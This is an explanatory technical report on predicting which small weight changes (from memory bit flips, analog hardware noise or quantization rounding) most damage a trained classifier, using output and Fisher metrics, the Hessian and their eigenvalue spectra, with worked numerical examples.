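# Predicting which small weight changes most damage a trained neural network

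## Small changes to weights and how their effect is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function does a job well, such as naming the object in a photograph. In practice, the weights change slightly after training because memory chips make errors, some hardware stores numbers only approximately, and engineers round weights to save space. A trained network usually tolerates such changes, but some changes of the same size severely damage its performance. Researchers in several fields have tried to predict which changes will do so.

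### What a classifier computes

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It computes a function f(x, w), where x is the picture as a list of pixel values and w is the list of all n weights. The function outputs a list of raw scores, called logits, with one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Class i gets the probability exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where zᵢ is the logit for class i and K is the number of classes. For example, logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse" become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

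Two common measures of the result are loss and accuracy. Training reduces the loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy, or minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss in the example is 0.42. Accuracy, the share of pictures that get the right label, is a cruder measure. If a small change to the weights moves the three logits to 1.6, 1.2 and 0.1, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.53 and the loss rises to 0.64, but the label is still "cat", so accuracy does not change. Because a network's outputs can shift a good deal before its accuracy changes, a method that predicts changes in outputs does not necessarily predict errors.

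The n weights of a network can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in an n-dimensional space, called weight space. Each point in that space is one complete setting of the network. Even the small image classifier that Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) put onto experimental hardware in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* has 361,722 weights, so its weight space has 361,722 dimensions. A perturbation is a change added to the weights of a trained network, and it has a size and a direction. Its size is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Its direction is the way the change divides among the weights. Adding 0.001 to every weight of that classifier gives a perturbation of size about 0.6, the same size as adding 0.6 to one weight and leaving the others unchanged.

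### Where the changes come from

Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and occasionally a bit flips. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) lists ionizing radiation, temperature swings and aggressively lowered supply voltages among the causes. Servers use error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logs of Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, omit single-bit errors because the hardware corrects them automatically, and that double-bit errors are rare.

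Protection is less consistent elsewhere. Bacellar and colleagues point out that chips in cars and medical implants often lack the power and silicon area for it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports that some cloud providers leave it off by default because it uses memory and reduces speed. Attackers can also cause bit flips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly activates a row of memory cells until bits flip in the neighboring rows, and three flips in one block can get past the error-correcting code.

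How much a bit flip matters depends on which bit it hits. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent (the power of two that sets its scale) and seven for its mantissa (the digits). *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) ranks the expected harm by how much each flip changes the number, with mantissa flips lowest, then sign flips, then exponent flips. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the top mantissa bit gives 0.75, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Bacellar and colleagues warn that analyses built on infinitesimal errors have trouble with large jumps like the last one. The methods that follow therefore apply only partly to memory errors.

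Analog hardware comes closer to the ideal case of slightly disturbing every weight at once. Such chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell (usually a pair of cells) and use the currents through the cells to multiply and add. This saves the energy of moving numbers to a processor, but makes the weights less precise. Joshi and colleagues put the error in existing devices at 1 to 10 percent of the intended conductance. Some of the error arises when the chip writes the weight, and some comes later, as the conductance fluctuates and drifts.

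An analog memory cell stores a weight as a level of charge, so any leak alters the computation, whereas a digital cell holds one of a few well-separated states and can lose a little charge without changing the stored number. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, split this leakage into an average drift, which adjusting the read voltage can largely cancel, and a scatter that differs from cell to cell, which needs other remedies. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, rely on the same split. They model analog errors as random noise with an average of zero because a constant offset is easy to correct, leaving only the scatter. They also scale the noise to the largest weights in each filter (a group of weights within a layer), since the chip has to fit all the weights into one fixed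 range of conductances.

Rounding is the only source of weight changes that engineers choose. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by restricting them to a grid of allowed values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest one. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that if the grid values are s apart, the error is at most s/2, except for weights beyond the ends of the grid, which are clipped to the nearest end and may move farther. *OptRot* (2025) gives the spacing for an evenly spaced grid of b bits as 2·w_max / (2ᵇ − 1), where w_max is the largest weight in absolute value. If w_max is 1, the maximum error is about 0.004 with 8 bits and about 0.067 with 4 bits. *TopoQuant* (2026) writes quantization as a single perturbation of the whole network, equal to the rounded weights minus the originals. Unlike analog noise, this perturbation is the same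 every time the same weights are rounded to the same grid.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

Particle strikes and analog scatter change weights at random, whereas an attacker who can choose which bits to flip will choose the ones that do the most harm. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) separates random hardware faults from deliberately crafted bit flips for this reason. Rounding fits neither category because it is neither random nor intended to do damage.

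To measure the effect of random perturbations, one draws many changes from some distribution, typically a bell curve for each weight, and averages the resulting loss or accuracy. The worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one up to a given size. Jacobson and colleagues compare a training method that minimizes the average loss under random noise with one that minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly is impractical, so the second method takes a single step of length ρ along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the starting point, and uses the loss there.

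Hardware engineers need to know both how often weight errors cause large failures and how bad those failures can get. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that in safety-critical uses the worst case often decides whether a chip is acceptable. It defines the worst case as the combination of weight errors, within a set bound, that gives the lowest accuracy. The bound comes from write-verify, an operation that limits the errors made when a chip writes weights into its memory cells. Random trials are a poor way to find the worst combination because there are so many weights to vary. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which studies simulated optical processors rather than image classifiers, explains that random testing estimates how often errors exceed a threshold, while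 a targeted search gives a lower bound on the largest possible error, since the search may have missed something worse.

Searching takes a lot of computation, though, and it finds only one bad perturbation without explaining why it is bad. It would be more useful to calculate the damaging directions directly, using matrices and their eigenvectors.

### Directions, eigenvectors and eigenvalues in a two-weight example

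*VisionMX* (Cohen, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rounding the weights of vision models to four bits, gives an example with two weights. The example's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). It describes how the loss curves upward as the weights move away from their trained values.

A direction in this space is a pair of numbers. (1, 0) means changing only the first weight, (1, 1) means raising both equally, and (1, −1) means raising the first while lowering the second by the same amount. The matrix turns a pair into a new pair by multiplying each row by the pair, entry by entry, and adding the results. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), which points a different way, and (1, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), which points the same way and is 1.5 times as long. A direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector, and the stretching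 factor is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvector here is (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.5.

The predicted rise in loss from a small change is half the dot product of the change with the matrix times the change. A step of length 1 raises the predicted loss by 0.75 along (1, 1) and by 0.25 along (1, −1). The first rise is three times the second, which is the ratio of the matrix's eigenvalues. No step of length 1 gives a larger predicted rise than the one along (1, 1).

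Cohen and colleagues use the matrix to show that a larger perturbation can have a smaller predicted effect on the loss. Their two weights are 1.40 and 4.90, and the four-bit grid includes the values 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 6 but nothing between 4 and 6. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value gives 1.5 and 4, with a predicted rise in loss of 0.365. Rounding the first weight to 2 instead, with the second still at 4, increases the squared size of the perturbation from 0.82 to 1.17 but reduces the predicted rise in loss to 0.315.

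The eigenvectors explain why. Nearest rounding changes the weights by (0.1, −0.9), and the alternative changes them by (0.6, −0.9), which lies much closer to (1, −1), the direction in which the loss rises least. Along (1, 1), where the loss rises most, the squared size of the change drops from 0.32 to 0.045 because the first weight's extra error partly offsets the effect of the second's. This offset can't be predicted from the size of the perturbation or from either weight alone.

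For a real network, the matrix has one row and one column for every weight, so 361,722 of each for the classifier above. The definitions stay the same, but nobody can work out the eigenvectors by hand, and even storing the matrix is hard.

### The question and its origins

A testable question is whether a trained network and the derivatives at its current weights are enough to compute which direction of change will do the most harm. This approach is local because it uses information from only one point in weight space and doesn't test any damaged networks. Whether it works depends on how far from that point the derivatives still predict the effect of a change, and on how closely the computed quantity tracks accuracy.

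Parts of the idea come from early work on pruning, which removes weights from a network. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989) used second derivatives of the training error to choose which weights to remove, and rejected the assumption that the smallest weights matter least. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) used the whole matrix of second derivatives, dropping the earlier simplification that each weight acts independently. Pruning uses this kind of ranking to find the changes that do little harm, whereas this report is about finding those that do the most.

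The notion of distance also comes separately from information geometry, which Shun-ichi Amari set out in a 1985 book. This field treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space and measures the distance between neighboring distributions. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Shu and Zhu (2019) applied it to image classifiers, measuring sensitivity to changes in the picture, in all the weights or in the weights of one layer. They noted that there was little work on changes to weights, as opposed to inputs. In the earliest study they knew of, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) added random noise to the weights of the image classifier AlexNet and tracked its performance.

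The rest of this report uses the formulation that Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) gave in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*. Brains keep working after losing cells and connections, and they wanted to know what gives artificial networks a similar resilience and where it fails. They were also concerned with memory errors and the growing number of networks on devices outside the data center. They proposed a new distance on weight space, under which two settings of the weights are close if the network's outputs are close, however much the weights themselves differ. For small perturbations, this distance is computed from a matrix, as the predicted loss is in the two-weight example, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the suspected weak points. Computing the distance requires no labeled pictures, because it compares the network's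 outputs before and after a change rather than comparing them with the right answers.

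## How a distance between networks is built from their outputs

The output-based distance for a small perturbation is computed by squaring the changes it causes in the network's logits for each picture, so that increases and decreases both count, and averaging over many pictures. This calculation produces a matrix called the output metric. The related Fisher metric measures changes in the predicted probabilities instead of the logits.

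### The output metric

Take one picture x and a network with n weights and m logits. Each logit has a derivative with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that weight changes. The Jacobian, J, is the table of these derivatives, with a row for each logit and a column for each weight. If d is a small perturbation,

f(x, w + d) ≈ f(x, w) + Jd.

The product Jd is a list of m numbers, one predicted change for each logit. Raghavan and colleagues square these numbers and add them up, which in matrix form gives

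|f(x, w + d) − f(x, w)|² ≈ (Jd)ᵀ(Jd) = dᵀ(JᵀJ)d.

The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. JᵀJ is an n × n matrix. Its entry for weights i and j is the derivative of each logit with respect to weight i times the derivative of the same logit with respect to weight j, summed over all the logits. A diagonal entry therefore measures how strongly one weight affects the logits. An off-diagonal entry is positive if raising one weight tends to move the logits in the same direction as raising the other, and negative if the two effects tend to cancel.

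The Jacobian, J, differs from picture to picture. Averaging JᵀJ over a set of pictures gives the output metric, G. For a weight perturbation d, dᵀGd is the predicted squared change in the logits, averaged over those pictures. Its square root is a distance in the same units as the logits, but both quantities rank perturbations in the same order.

The same matrix appears in work with other aims. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants in deep neural networks*, derive it in the same way and note that its eigenvalues determine how robust the outputs are to changes in the weights. Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, train networks with a more general form, JᵀMJ. The matrix M defines distance between outputs, and the Jacobian J converts it into a distance between weights. Geometers call the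 result a pullback metric. The output metric is the case where M is the identity matrix, so all logits count equally.

### A network with two weights

A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes f = w₁w₂x. With x = 1 and w = (2, 0.5), the output is 1. The derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂x = 0.5 and w₁x = 2, so J = (0.5, 2). The output metric JᵀJ has the rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4).

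One eigenvector points along J and has eigenvalue 0.5² + 2² = 4.25, so it is the steep direction. The other, (2, −0.5), is perpendicular to J and has eigenvalue 0, so it is the flat direction.

A step of length 0.1 along the steep direction takes the weights to about (2.0243, 0.5970). The predicted squared change in the output is 0.1² × 4.25 = 0.0425, so the predicted change is 0.206, and the actual change is 0.2085. A step of the same length along the flat direction takes the weights to about (2.0970, 0.4757). The predicted change is zero, and the actual change is about −0.002. The steep step changes the output nearly ninety times as much as the flat one.

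If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, the output changes by 0.5d₁ + 2d₂ + d₁d₂. The small errors come from the d₁d₂ term, which the Jacobian omits. This term shrinks with the square of the step length, so a step one-tenth as long would make the error a hundred times smaller, but the predicted change along the steep direction only ten times smaller.

This network's output depends on its weights only through their product, so every pair of weights with a product of 1 gives the same outputs. Those pairs lie on a curve, and the flat direction is the tangent to that curve at (2, 0.5). A straight step along the tangent gradually leaves the curve, so the output changes slightly.

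### Why the distance can be zero

Since dᵀGd is an average of squares, it is never negative. It can be zero even when d is not, because some perturbations have no first-order effect on any logit for any picture in the set. The matrix G is therefore positive semi-definite, but not positive definite, which would require every nonzero step to have a positive length.

Pehle and Slotine note that pullback metrics are not positive definite in general. Their training method has to invert the metric's matrix, which is impossible if an eigenvalue is zero, so they add a second matrix to it. Predicting damage doesn't require an inverse, so the zero eigenvalues can be left in. Their eigenvectors give the directions in which the network should tolerate a small weight change.

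The output metric must often have many zero eigenvalues. Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, apply the same linear approximation to a batch of inputs by stacking their Jacobians into one tall table, with a row for each output of each input. The output metric is the transpose of this table times the table, divided by the number of inputs. Its rank, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, can't exceed the number of rows in the table, which is the number of inputs times the number of outputs.

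A ten-class network with 361,722 weights would be the size of the classifier that Joshi and colleagues put onto analog hardware. With 1,000 pictures, its output metric has at most 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues, ten per picture, so at least 351,722 independent directions have a predicted effect of exactly zero on those pictures. Some of these directions have no predicted effect only because the sample is small, and moving the weights along them may well change the outputs for other pictures. With about 36,200 pictures or more, the limit of ten per picture exceeds the number of weights and no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues.

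Other zero eigenvalues come from the structure of the network and remain no matter how many pictures one uses. In the two-weight network, an input of x = 3 has the Jacobian (1.5, 6), which points the same way as (0.5, 2). Averaging over the two inputs therefore makes the nonzero eigenvalue five times as large and leaves the other at zero.

### The Fisher metric

The output metric treats a logit change of 0.2 the same way whether the network is almost certain of its answer or nearly undecided. The probabilities do not respond equally in the two cases. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, p before the perturbation and q after it, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

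KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/q_K).

It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

For a softmax classifier, ln pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), where A(z) is the logarithm of exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K). If a perturbation changes the logits by δ, putting this into the formula gives

KL = A(z + δ) − A(z) − (p₁δ₁ + … + p_Kδ_K).

The derivative of A with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ. The first-order part of A(z + δ) − A(z) is therefore the same as the sum in brackets, and the two cancel. The leading term that remains involves the second derivatives of A. These form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. To second order,

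KL ≈ ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ.

The last step is to replace δ with Jd, the change in the logits that the perturbation causes, and to average over inputs. The result is

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd, with F = E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J],

where E means the average over inputs. F is the Fisher metric. It is a pullback metric like G, but M is now diag(p) − ppᵀ instead of the identity.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the relation for probabilistic models in general, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the perturbation. The KL divergence usually changes when p and q are swapped, but Martens notes that the second-order term does not, so F measures local distance in both directions. Karakida and colleagues omit the factor of ½, which does not affect a ranking.

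The expression δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. In the earlier example, the logits for "cat", "dog" and "horse" changed by −0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the original probabilities were 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The squared logit changes sum to 0.20. The weighted variance is 0.069, and the predicted KL divergence is half of that, 0.034. The actual KL divergence is 0.036.

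The two metrics differ, for example, when a perturbation raises every logit by the same amount. If we think of F as a variance, that variance is zero, so the Fisher metric measures no change. This is correct, because softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The output metric still measures a change, so it can give a high rank to a direction that affects no prediction.

### What confidence does to the two metrics

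The metrics also differ in how they treat confident predictions. If a network's only output, f, is used as a logit to choose between two classes, the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then reduces to the number p(1 − p), and for one input the Fisher metric is the output metric times that number.

In the two-weight network, the logit is 1, p is 0.731 and p(1 − p) is 0.197. For the step of 0.1 along the steep direction, the predicted KL divergence is 0.0042 and the actual value is 0.0041. Adding a constant of 5 to the network's output raises the logit to 6 and p to 0.9975. The Jacobian is still (0.5, 2), so the output metric stays the same, but the factor p(1 − p) drops to 0.0025, so the Fisher metric shrinks about eightyfold.

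Karakida and colleagues observed this effect when they trained five networks with three layers of weights, each 2,000 units wide, to sort 100 artificial inputs into two classes using the cross-entropy loss. The largest eigenvalue of the output metric stayed constant during training, while that of the Fisher metric fell toward zero as the networks became more confident. Theory predicts a constant output-metric eigenvalue for very wide networks, whose Jacobian hardly changes during training. In narrower networks, this eigenvalue may change.

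This shrinkage is appropriate for small perturbations, which barely change a confident network's probabilities, but it can make the Fisher metric badly wrong for perturbations large enough to change the answer. For example, moving the logit from 6 to 0 takes the network from near certainty to a probability of one half. The KL divergence is 0.68, but the second-order formula, using the factor at the starting point, predicts 0.044, about one-fifteenth of that. The squared change in the logit avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for how far the logit has to move before the label changes, which needs to be treated separately.

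The two metrics are the same when a network predicts a number instead of a class and we treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The KL divergence is then exactly half the squared change in the output, so F equals G. This is the natural way to interpret a network trained to minimize squared error. For classifiers, Karakida and colleagues show that the Fisher metric also measures a squared change in outputs, if we take the outputs to be the square roots of the probabilities and multiply the squared change by four.

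### How the metrics relate to the Hessian

The Hessian, which the early pruning methods used, depends on the correct labels, unlike either metric. For a softmax classifier with the cross-entropy loss, applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J] + E[(p₁ − y₁)∇²f₁ + … + (p_K − y_K)∇²f_K].

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ∇²fₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of logit k with respect to the weights. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It equals the Fisher metric because the second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits do not depend on the label. Martens shows that the equality also holds for squared error. For classifiers, the equality requires treating softmax as part of the loss rather than the network.

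The second part contains the residuals, p − y, which are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. It is zero if the network fits every example perfectly or if the logits are linear in the weights. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix using the total size of the residuals and the maximum curvature of the outputs.

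The residuals can also cancel on average. Martens describes the Fisher metric as the expected Hessian when labels are drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. If those probabilities match the true label frequencies, the Fisher metric and the Hessian agree with enough data, even though individual residuals are not zero.

The two-weight network shows how much the residuals can matter. Suppose it predicts the number 1 and the loss is half the squared error. If the correct answer is also 1, the Hessian equals the output metric. If the correct answer is 2, the Hessian has the rows (0.25, 0) and (0, 4), with eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25, so no direction is flat. If the correct answer is 0, the rows are (0.25, 2) and (2, 4), and one eigenvalue is about −0.62, which means the loss curves downward along its eigenvector. The output metric never has a negative eigenvalue, because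 it measures how much the output changes and not whether the change reduces the loss.

Only the off-diagonal entries changed in this example. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is otherwise a straight line. In these networks, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide for weights within one layer, wherever the Hessian exists. They can differ for weights in different layers, because those weights multiply each other and their product has curvature even if every ReLU acts as a straight line. Martens's remark that the two matrices coincide throughout such networks is a common simplification.

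Agreement between the Fisher metric and the Hessian at a perfect fit is also less significant for softmax classifiers than it seems, because their probabilities reach 0 and 1 only in the limit of infinitely large logits, where both matrices shrink to zero. In the two-weight classifier with a logit of 6 and a correct answer, the Fisher metric is 0.0025 times the matrix with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4), and the Hessian is 0.0025 times a matrix with rows very close to (0.25, 0) and (0, 4). The difference is tiny in absolute terms but as large as before relative to the matrices. The top eigenvalues, 4.25 and 4 before the common factor, are still similar, but the Fisher metric's flat direction is not flat for the Hessian.

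Another difference is that the Hessian alone predicts the change in loss only where the gradient is zero, since otherwise the loss also has a first-order term. Training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. The distance between the original and perturbed networks never has a first-order term, because it is zero when the weights are unchanged and cannot be negative. The Fisher metric therefore applies even to networks that have not finished converging, as Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022) point out in their paper on *FIT*, a method for predicting the effects of quantization.

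### The empirical Fisher and its limits

Many papers replace the Fisher metric with a matrix called the empirical Fisher. Let g be the gradient of the loss for one picture and one label. The Fisher metric can also be written as the average of ggᵀ over pictures and all possible labels, with each label weighted by the probability the network gives it. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label for each picture, so it needs only the gradients that training already computes.

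The term "empirical Fisher" can be confusing. Kunstner and colleagues point out that statisticians often use it for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, with "empirical" meaning only that the average runs over a sample of inputs. Karakida and colleagues use it this way. The matrix that uses the correct labels does not estimate the Fisher metric, because the labels do not come from the network's predicted probabilities.

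The gradient for a picture is Jᵀ(p − y), so it shrinks as the network's answer approaches the correct one. For a binary classifier, the empirical Fisher for one picture is JᵀJ times (p − y)². The table gives the largest eigenvalue of each matrix for the two-weight network, both unchanged and with 5 added to the output.

| Matrix | Factor multiplying JᵀJ | Logit of 1 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
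| Output metric | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Fisher metric | p(1 − p) | 0.84 | 0.010 |
| Empirical Fisher, first class correct | (1 − p)² | 0.31 | 0.000026 |
| Empirical Fisher, second class correct | p² | 2.27 | 4.23 |

At a perfect fit, the empirical Fisher vanishes even where the true curvature does not. Martens gives an example with a single weight θ, an output equal to θ, a target of 0 and a loss of ½θ². The Hessian and the Fisher metric are both 1 for every θ, but the empirical Fisher is θ², so it is a hundred times too small at θ = 0.1 and a hundred times too large at θ = 10. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, for squared error in general, the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the residuals shrink, while the Fisher metric approaches the Hessian.

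The empirical Fisher counts some pictures far more than others, which is a more serious problem than getting the scale of the whole matrix wrong, because a scale error alone wouldn't change the ranking of directions. Suppose that 1,000 pictures all have a logit of 6 and Jacobians of similar size, and that the network is right about all but one. Each picture contributes about the same amount to the Fisher metric, but the single misclassified picture accounts for more than 99 percent of the empirical Fisher. The top eigenvectors of the empirical Fisher would then show which weights affect the output for that one picture, and a direction that disrupts the other 999 could rank low.

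Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher converges to the true one only under two conditions: the model must be able to reproduce the true probabilities of the labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find them. They are responding to supporters of the empirical Fisher, who often argue that a good fit to the data is enough. Large networks that are flexible enough to meet the first condition usually fail the second. They fit the training data almost perfectly, so the individual gradients nearly vanish. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good approximation either. In their tests with logistic regression, a simple classifier, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation in a case with 73 percent accuracy and a poor one in cases with at least 85 percent.

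Some evidence favors the empirical Fisher. Zandonati and colleagues used it in their quantization method and compared it with the Hessian on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They computed the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, for each block of each network. The traces were very similar for three of the networks and differed by a roughly constant factor for the fourth, so the two matrices put the blocks in much the same order. ImageNet is hard enough that many networks leave sizable errors on their training pictures, which may be why the gradients had not vanished. The comparison also covers only each block's trace, and two matrices with the same trace can have entirely different steep directions.

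Kunstner and colleagues note that one can get an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher metric with the same amount of computation as the substitute. For each picture, one draws a random label from the network's own predicted probabilities and uses its gradient in place of the gradient for the correct label, then takes the average. Saving computation is therefore not a strong reason to accept the substitute.

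## Why a few directions matter and most do not

In a trained classifier, a few of the output metric's eigenvalues are usually large and most are close to zero. These eigenvalues, together called the spectrum, determine how much more damage a worst-case perturbation can do than a random one of the same size.

### Splitting a perturbation into eigenvectors

The eigenvectors of the output metric G are perpendicular to one another, so any perturbation d is a sum of separate steps along them:

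d = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ.

Here vᵢ is an eigenvector of length 1 and cᵢ is the distance moved along it. Multiplying d by G stretches each step by its eigenvalue λᵢ, and the products of steps along different eigenvectors are zero because those steps are perpendicular. Raghavan and colleagues therefore write the predicted squared change in the logits as

dᵀGd = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + cₙ²λₙ.

If the perturbation has size r, the squares c₁², …, cₙ² add up to r². The most damaging perturbation of that size lies entirely along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, so c₁² = r² and the predicted squared change is r²λ₁.

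A random perturbation favors no direction, so on average each square gets an equal share, r²/n. The average predicted squared change is then

r²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)/n = r² tr(G)/n.

The trace, tr(G), also equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, so computing it doesn't require finding the eigenvalues. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) estimates the trace of a Hessian H by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v.

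The formula assumes independent noise of the same strength on every weight. If some weights are noisier than others, as on analog chips where the noise scales with the largest weight in each filter, the average becomes the sum of each weight's noise variance times its diagonal entry in G.

### An example with a million weights

Suppose a network has a million weights, ten eigenvalues of 10, and 999,990 equal eigenvalues that add up to 10. The trace is 110. A random perturbation of size 1 has an average predicted squared change of 110/1,000,000, or 0.00011. For the worst perturbation of size 1, the figure is 10, about 90,000 times as much. The square roots give logit changes of about 0.01 in the random case and 3.2 in the worst case, a ratio of about 300.

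Repeating the random trial hardly helps find the worst case. The result varies from draw to draw by about 40 percent of its average, but the chance of a draw reaching even 1 percent of the worst squared change is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. A random step would have to be about 300 times as long as the worst step to do the same predicted damage.

The ten steep directions also produce 91 percent of a random step's predicted effect, even though on average they receive only 0.001 percent of its squared length.

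The worst predicted change is nλ₁/tr(G) times the average over random directions. If all the eigenvalues were equal, this ratio would be 1 no matter how many weights the network had. A large ratio requires both many weights and very uneven eigenvalues.

Raghavan and colleagues call a direction vulnerable if its eigenvalue is above 0.001, a cutoff that depends on the units of the weights and outputs. They found that fewer than one direction in 1,000 was vulnerable in two small networks trained on handwritten digits, and fewer than one in 10,000 in VGG-11, a larger image classifier. They use the fraction of vulnerable directions, ρ, to derive an upper bound of r²ρλ₁ on the average effect of a random perturbation.

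That bound ignores the flat directions. In the example, ρ is 0.00001 and the bound is 0.0001, slightly below the true average of 0.00011. The error would be much larger if every flat direction had an eigenvalue just under 0.001. Together they would then add almost 0.001 to the average, almost ten times the contribution of the steep ones.

### How shared gradients create steep directions

The output metric is built from the gradients of the logits, which are the rows of the Jacobian. The part that the gradients for different pictures share adds up in one direction, while their differences are spread over many directions.

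For example, suppose a network has one output and its gradients on 1,000 pictures all have a squared length of 1. Half of this squared length lies along a direction common to all the pictures, and the other half lies along a separate direction for each picture, perpendicular to all the others. The output metric then has one eigenvalue of about 0.5 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.0005, so a modest overlap between gradients makes one direction about a thousand times as steep as the other 999.

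Karakida and colleagues prove that something similar happens in very wide networks with random weights. They assume the weights come from a bell curve whose variance is inversely proportional to the width, M, and the inputs are random noise. The number of outputs, C, stays fixed as the width grows. The network must also have bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's input) or units whose average output is not zero, such as ReLUs.

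The last condition produces the overlap. The derivative of a logit with respect to a weight is the activity of the unit feeding into the weight, multiplied by how strongly the receiving unit affects the logit. If the units' average activity is not zero, gradients for different inputs share a component.

In a network of width M, the derivative of a logit with respect to a weight is typically about 1/√M. There are about M² weights, so the squared length of a logit's gradient grows in proportion to M. A fixed fraction of this squared length comes from a component shared by all inputs. Each of the C logits therefore contributes one steep direction, its average gradient, with an eigenvalue proportional to M. The average eigenvalue over all directions is proportional to C/M. Doubling the width doubles the steep eigenvalues and halves the average, so the ratio of the damage from the worst perturbation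 to the damage from a random one of the same size quadruples.

With many inputs, that gap is, by their formulas, about n/C times the fraction of squared gradient length that the inputs share, where n is the number of weights and C is the number of outputs. For a million weights, ten outputs and a shared fraction of one half, the gap is about 50,000.

Karakida and colleagues checked the prediction on 100 random networks with ten outputs and layers 200 units wide. The ten largest eigenvalues from each network formed a separate group above the rest. The theory also predicts that subtracting each logit's average over the inputs eliminates these outliers, because it removes the shared component.

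In the output metric, the C largest eigenvalues become equal as the width grows, so the corresponding directions are equally damaging. Softmax changes this in the Fisher metric, where the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ gives the logits unequal importance and spreads out the large eigenvalues. Each is still no larger than the eigenvalue of the same rank in the output metric.

Karakida and colleagues count C large eigenvalues in the Fisher metric as well. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, count C − 1, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

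### What training changes

The random-weight result gives a reason to expect steep directions before training. It carries over to trained networks only if they are so wide that training barely changes the Jacobian. Its inputs are also not divided into classes, so it doesn't explain how a trained classifier's steep directions relate to classes such as cats and dogs.

Measurements show that the Hessian's spectrum depends on both the data and the training. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) replaced images of handwritten digits with random patterns and kept the same network. The spectrum was different both before and after training.

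*Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) tracks the Fisher metric as ResNet20, a network with about 270,000 weights, trains on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned to classify every training photograph correctly. Training left the metric with about ten large eigenvalues and moved many of the moderate ones toward zero.

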